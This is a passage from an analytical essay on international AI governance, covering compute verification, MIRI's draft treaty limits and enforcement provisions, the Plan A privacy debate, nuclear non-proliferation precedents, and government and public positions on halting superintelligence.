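Engineers have since started on this work. Amodo is building a pilot that repeats parts of a computation to check what a rack of Nvidia chips has done, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that operators could add quickly to existing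 data centers. But in 2026 the American think tank IFP was still recommending that government and industry build a fully verifiable data center. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that verifying rules on data centers is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. That estimate seems reasonable, but testing one rack is much easier than catching a hostile state that controls the data center.

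People disagree most about controls built into the chips. These could give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip has done, and some versions are already common because they protect against hackers. But a supplier could hide a backdoor in the design, and the United States and China have little reason to trust each other's chips. An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip report a false location. Some mechanisms that let inspectors check a chip would also let somebody switch it off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve before a chip is switched off this way.

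External taps avoid some of these problems. Rival governments can examine the devices together before installing them, and can attach some versions to older chips. But a tap intercepts everything that passes along the cable. Keeping that data private would require analyzing it inside sealed equipment that reports only whether the operator kept the rules.

Skeptics doubt that monitoring chips can replace monitoring people for AI in general. Inspectors can control uranium without monitoring anyone who uses electricity. But AI chips are general-purpose, so checking what they are used for means looking at what people do with them, even if only with automated tools. The objection is weaker for training, where a few large companies run a few large jobs, than for everyday use of AI by hundreds of millions of people.

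### How narrow is a strict version?

One of the strictest proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades.

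The draft measures training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and anything larger would be banned. Some existing models took more than that to train. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous.

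Governments would also find existing chips and move larger clusters to supervised sites. The limit is 16 H100-equivalents, meaning the capacity of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run might use 40% of that:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

At this speed, a cluster takes about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a cluster just inside the limit could therefore cross the monitoring threshold without an inspector on site, but could hardly cross the ban threshold by accident. To reach the ban threshold in 18 days, they would have to link 100 such clusters, with $50 million worth of chips in total, and would lose speed if the clusters were far apart.

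These rules would not cover phones, laptops or game consoles, but they would affect many organizations besides the leading AI companies, because a university department or a startup might own two standard servers, which can hold 16 H100s. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest an even lower limit of perhaps eight unmonitored H100s per person. They regret the restriction, but argue that hampering a few interesting projects with a limit that is too low is better than everyone dying because it was too high. Their argument is strong if they are right about superintelligence, but someone who thinks the danger is remote has much less reason to accept such a wide safety margin.

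### From chips to researchers

A fixed compute limit becomes less protective as researchers find more efficient ways to train AI. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. That requirement would fall below MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ in about six and a half years if it halved every year, or in less than four and a half if it halved every eight months. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but with each reduction they would have to supervise more computers, including smaller ones.

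MIRI's answer is to restrict research as well. Under the draft, governments would ban work that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and would look for violations through interviews and whistleblowers. In *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that outlawing the publication of clever new algorithms would deter 99.9% of people and nearly all corporations. Police and intelligence agencies would pursue the rest, treating underground research networks as seriously as someone enriching uranium in a garage.

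A ban on AI research would require monitoring people as well as chips. How intrusive this becomes depends on how many people could make the forbidden discoveries. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate from the staff of leading AI companies that hundreds or a few thousand people have the necessary skills, but they also note that the world has tens of millions of software engineers. Keeping track of a few thousand specialists is far from mass surveillance, but finding a secret network among tens of millions of programmers could require reading a great many private messages. If most improvements need large experiments, limits on compute would already prevent some of them, and a research ban would add less.

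Yudkowsky and Soares accept that time matters, and their answer to *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?* begins "By acting soon." They expect that if people could train superintelligence on ordinary consumer hardware, the controls would have to become onerous and would still fail sooner. AI would then be the sort of danger that Bostrom thought required preventive policing.

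### Plan A and the privacy objection

The most detailed alternative to MIRI's halt is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In this scenario, which the group describes as a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China regulate AI together and delay superintelligence until 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two countries take control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them to licensed data centers that each side can audit. Companies keep training AI, but under a capability limit that both governments raise together.

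The project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous breakthrough with the remaining hidden chips. It does not propose a world government. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that the plan treats the absence of a global central planner as a constraint and that the deal does not create one.

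Some readers nevertheless called the plan a global panopticon. Alexander, who wrote some of its text but is not a named author, answered them in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections, much as American drug factories and pharmacies do for Xanax. He guesses that the AI chip industry would go from about average regulation to being among the 5% of industries with the most burdensome rules. Few people feel oppressed by the rules for Xanax factories, and there are far fewer chip factories. He adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration had already made chipmakers verify their customers, and that he had heard no protest from the people now warning of dystopia.

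Ordinary devices would stay outside the rules at first. The plan estimates that training one leading model would require linking 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly. But if production of consumer devices were on course to double, governments might cap and tax them, or require designs that cannot train AI. Alexander says that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. If that continued, MIRI's $500,000 cluster would cost about $84,000 after five years and $14,000 after ten, so a rule that now affects institutions would start to affect hobbyists. Alexander also writes that verifiable deals between rivals become impossible once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI.

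Controls on training also don't affect models whose weights are already public. Shavit conceded that people can copy weights undetectably and run them on consumer chips. Plan A would leave such models alone but forbid companies to train new ones for open release after 2030. Alexander accepts that this would be a real loss of freedom, though he suspects that few companies would give away models that cost billions to train. The plan would instead make companies publish their research, so that others with enough compute could build comparable systems. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban and drop the publication rule.

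Defenders of open models value them partly for privacy. In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on LessWrong, the critic points out that a medium-sized company can run an open model on its own servers, and that individuals can buy access from firms that specialize in confidentiality. The critic argues that even people who never use these options benefit from them, as with strong encryption, because they can switch if they become a target and because a government cannot treat everyone who uses the private option as a suspect. Others replied that few people use open models this way, and that terrorists could use sufficiently capable ones to engineer a pandemic. The privacy benefit is real, but it would not justify releasing a model that could reliably help someone do that.

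*Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a larger objection, that Plan A would let governments observe almost anything of importance. This is harder to answer with the comparison to Xanax factories. Plan A would put almost all AI in data centers with optical taps that give governments physical access to what the AI reads and writes, in readable form. The plan assumes that nearly all business, engineering and politics will depend on AI by then. It promises that some AI services will keep no record of users' conversations, but according to the critique, it limits the fully protected services to the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. Computing power equal to another 100 million chips would carry a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. At those caps, about 99.9% of AI computing would have neither guarantee.

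Alexander's essay hardly deals with this. He is right that registering chip factories is ordinary regulation, but access to everybody's conversations with AI is not. His best answer is that such monitoring already happens, as when OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. Another commenter replied that American officials must now ask a company for its records and give a reason, while the taps would give them direct access.

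One Plan A author replied to the critic that surveillance would be worse under the other plans the project compared, except for a shutdown of AI development, which is closer to the halt MIRI wants. The author added that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open models and with much more private computing. The intrusion is therefore partly a choice, since governments could monitor training strictly and leave most everyday use private. Structured transparency might also let a tap confirm that a data center is running an approved model without revealing any conversations, if engineers can build equipment that rival states trust.

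The critic still doubts that governments would keep the privacy promises. Plan A contains elaborate measures to stop a country from leaving the deal. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, American chips would run only while China kept sending them encrypted "continue" messages, and Chinese chips would likewise depend on American messages. The critic found nothing comparable to make either government respect its own citizens' privacy. One defender of the plan hopes competition would help, because European governments would want AI that could handle state secrets without their neighbors listening, and companies could offer similar protection to the public. The critic expects governments to keep that protection for themselves.

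## Enforcing an agreement without a world government

In Plan A, the United States and China could each shut off the other's chips, because there is no court or police force above them to punish a violation. Arms treaties have always had this problem. Governments keep these treaties when they expect that others would notice cheating, that cheating would hurt them more than it helped, and that the other side will comply. People who disagree about whether this could work for AI often cite the same precedent, nuclear weapons.

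### The nuclear precedent

After Hiroshima, Albert Einstein and many other prominent people argued that only a world government could prevent nuclear war. The American government proposed a narrower but still drastic plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mining onward. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up the veto, so the plan failed.

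Governments then built a more modest system. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five states kept their bombs and the other members promised not to build any. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine have them. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and that North Korea signed it and left.

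Nuclear weapons are still a danger. Nine countries have roughly 12,000 warheads, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. According to Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop the bomb from spreading. But governments slowed the spread without one, and ordinary people never had to take orders from the IAEA.

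The record of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is good evidence that inspectors with a narrow job can restrain a technology without governing the world, but weaker evidence that they can stop it completely. Four countries, about 2% of the world's states, got the bomb outside the treaty. That is a good record for a weapon that governments can deter one another from using, but it would be a total failure for superintelligence if, as MIRI believes, a single one could kill everyone.

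The incentives also differ from those for nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the strongest states keep the nuclear weapons it denied to everyone else, whereas the United States and China would have to give up the most under a halt to AI. AI also earns companies a great deal of money, which bombs do not. On the other hand, a secret bomb is useful to its owner, while a government that expected superintelligence to kill its own people would have no reason to build it secretly. The difficulty is getting governments to believe that, because there has been no demonstration of superintelligence comparable to Hiroshima, which showed everyone what an atomic bomb does.

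### The airstrike in TIME

In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky's response in TIME, argued that this was far too little and called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large computing clusters, limit the computing power used for training and lower that limit as algorithms improved, and track every GPU (the type of chip used for most AI) that was sold.

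He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, other states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In his view, diplomats should say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would run some risk of such an exchange.

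A reporter raised the article at a White House briefing. Vice gave it a harsh reading in its headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. Others accused Yudkowsky of inciting violence or wanting to drop nuclear bombs on data centers.

Yudkowsky replied that he meant conventional missiles, and that the nuclear risk was retaliation by the other side. He supports the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He distinguishes force that states announce in advance, so that people can avoid it, from attacks by individuals, which he condemns. He thinks such attacks would achieve nothing, because if one company were ruined, others would buy the chips it would have used. He repeated this in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

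That essay also considers what to do if North Korea, with around 50 nuclear bombs, stole chips and built an unmonitored data center. Yudkowsky would have diplomats explain that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the data center with conventional weapons if it stayed open. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would not let the fear of one prevent the strike. He wants the threat to be blunt because wars can start when one government misjudges what another will fight over, as Saddam Hussein may have done before invading Kuwait in 1990.

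Yudkowsky's reply deals with the misquotations but does not show that the threat would work. Critics asked readers to imagine China threatening to bomb Silicon Valley unless the United States closed OpenAI within six months. Washington would almost certainly refuse, because giving in would invite more ultimatums. It might also hide its data centers and speed up its research. Another nuclear power could react the same way to an American threat.

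Yudkowsky concedes that treaties normally bind only the states that sign them, and that attacking a state that hasn't signed would be extraordinary. He cites as a precedent Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the attack drove Saddam Hussein to pursue a bomb more seriously and in secret. A government that lost a data center to an attack might also try again in secret. But it would first need new chips, and a coalition that controlled the chip factories could refuse to supply them.

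### Inspectors or a single laboratory

Two months after the TIME article, Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI proposed a milder arrangement in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for AI projects above some level of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how companies deploy them. It would leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

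Under this proposal companies could keep building more capable AI, so inspectors would need to know which systems were too dangerous. The IAEA has an easier task because it can treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, while nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI. But the IAEA has no forces of its own. If it finds a serious violation, it can report the country to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a response.

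Another proposal would end the race by allowing only one institution in the world to develop advanced AI. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis described this institution, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), in 2023. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and others published in 2024, also includes a joint international laboratory.

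A single laboratory would have no rival to beat, so it would not have to cut corners. But if it succeeded, whoever controlled it might have the kind of power Bostrom attributes to a singleton. A laboratory set up to avoid a world government could therefore end up creating one, unless its members could stop any faction from taking it over.

### A council of two

Under MIRI's draft treaty, nobody would build superintelligence, even jointly, until it could be done safely. Article III creates an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China. The council sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints a Director-General to run a technical body. Both members must agree to any new decision, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General can change the limits on training, chip clusters or research without asking the council first,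 but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Article XI requires a state accused of a violation to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

Article XII defines those actions, which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Any member may take them against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Force is a last resort, so except in an emergency, states should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. An attacker must announce what it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not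 annex territory or use the attack to change the target's government. The other members promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. They argue that this right may have to cover pre-emptive action because superintelligence would threaten every state. This is a stretch, because Article 51 refers to self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disputed how far it allows a state to strike first. A country that never joined the agreement would also not have promised to accept an attack on its data centers.

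Leaving would also be hard. Article XV requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that time, the departing state must hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterward. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed. They mention stronger options, such as a switch that would let each superpower permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

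This arrangement is not a world government, because the council has no army and cannot tax citizens or make law on other subjects. Each state enforces the rules within its own borders. Between the United States and China, it resembles ordinary arms control, because neither can be outvoted.

For countries outside the council, the agreement is closer to rule by two powers. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect once the council agrees, and other members can only make recommendations. The council may add members but does not have to. Scher and colleagues defend the small council as faster and more realistic, since no AI agreement would work without these two countries. They are probably right, but a council this small gives countries like Brazil and India little reason to regard the rules as their own.

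The two vetoes also weaken enforcement against China and the United States, the countries where it matters most. An inspection of a suspected secret site needs the council's consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. If findings of guilt also need consensus, either could block a finding against itself. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services and on its inspectors at declared sites, where nobody may start a monitored training run without approval from both countries. Each could also threaten to leave the treaty or to attack. The treaty would give the two nuclear powers better information about each other, but there would be no higher authority to settle a serious dispute between them.

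*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distributes power differently. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. A simple majority can order an inspection, and no state has a veto. All treaty members meet at least once a year to decide overall policy, with one vote each. This is fairer to smaller states and makes it harder for a great power to hide a violation. But it would require the great powers to give up the veto, which the Soviet Union refused to do in 1946, so a version they would sign would probably constrain them less.

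Taiwan, the home of the chipmaker TSMC, is a special problem because China claims it as a province. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections there. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Too much power for governments?

MIRI answers people who fear such an agreement by first pointing to the powers that states already have. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies says in *Chapter 13* that governments can already ban dangerous technology, and in *Can a technology really be stopped?* it lists American rules on medicines, nuclear power, childcare and even hairdressing. Yudkowsky and Soares think many such rules do more harm than good, and they believe American drug regulation kills more people than it saves, so their support for a ban does not come from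 a general liking for regulation. But their own examples show that regulators can keep harmful rules for decades, which is a reason to worry about a treaty of unlimited duration.

Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian governments could abuse centralized data centers and lists of researchers, but they argue that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This argument is strong against an unregulated race but weaker against one in which courts and legislatures supervise the companies. Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards, including narrow legal powers and transparency, but most of the design work remains.

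### States that refuse

In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no nation that understood the threat would reject a ban, because its leaders don't want to die either. They think people who expect defections are imagining different odds, such as a 95% chance that AI brings its maker wealth and power and a 5% chance that it kills everyone. They accept that some state might gamble on those odds.

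This concession matters because many experts are closer to those odds than to Yudkowsky's. Scher and colleagues write that many put the chance of extinction at around 10%. They consider that more than enough to justify a halt, and for humanity as a whole it may be. But a ruler who expects to lose a war or an election might accept a 10% risk for a 90% chance of dominance. Shared fear alone would hold an agreement together only if leaders came to believe the danger was much greater than 10%. Otherwise, the coalition would have to make cheating unattractive for other reasons.

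Under MIRI's proposal, members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while states that stayed out could face sanctions and would be unable to buy AI chips. If those measures failed, the coalition could use force. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The strikes show that a powerful state will sometimes attack a weaker one to stop a dangerous program, but they are weak evidence of what anyone would do if the violator were Russia or one of the two council members.

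Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A deal between the two governments would therefore provide useful time even before other states joined, and that time could be used to persuade them.

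MIRI's *Summary* describes a path to the treaty in stages, beginning with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then open secure lines between senior officials, give notice of major training runs and keep investing in verification research. Only after that would they negotiate binding limits and test verification methods together. None of the early steps requires much trust between the two countries, and each would be useful even if the treaty never followed.

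### Relying on national power

Other strategists would do without a global authority. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose deterrence through sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and moving to strikes on data centers if necessary. Because every state would expect this, none would try.

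The main objection is that nobody can tell when to strike. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a training run that will produce a decisive advantage may look like any other. A government could attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. MIRI's Protective Actions rest on similar threats, but the treaty would add inspections and agreed limits, giving governments a clearer idea of what would provoke an attack.

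Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the American government to take charge instead. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicts a national project to build superintelligence, with tight security against Chinese spies. A healthy lead over China would give the United States time to make its systems safe, and it could later offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. But the lead may be too short. If it is about six months and making superintelligence safe takes years, the government would have to either stop and lose its lead or continue and risk catastrophe. Announcing such a project would also encourage China to start its own.

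*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, describes a broader version in which a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority while offering the benefits to countries that joined. Rivals would have to choose between joining on its terms and falling behind. A government that expected this might steal the technology or attack before the lead became decisive. If the coalition succeeded, it could hold the same unchallengeable power that people fear in a world government, though several countries would share it.

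### Governments and publics

The American government opposes global control of AI. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI".

President Trump has been more open to checking whether other countries keep their promises. At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, he proposed an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons. This suggests that his administration objects less to verification than to an international body with authority over American companies, though the proposal is far from a treaty on AI. An agreement between two governments that created no large new institution would fit that position better than MIRI's 15-seat council.

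China presents itself as a supporter of global governance. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. China has emphasized shared standards and help for poorer countries, but the proposal did not include a halt to superintelligence or inspectors in Chinese data centers. The UN has gone no further. In 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither can bind a state.

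The public is more cautious than either government, at least in the United States. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody ever should. Supporters of a treaty often cite such results, but people who want AI companies to wait may not want Chinese inspectors in American data centers, or a war over a data center in a third country. A poll that included the inspections and the risk of war would be a much better guide to whether voters would support an enforceable agreement.
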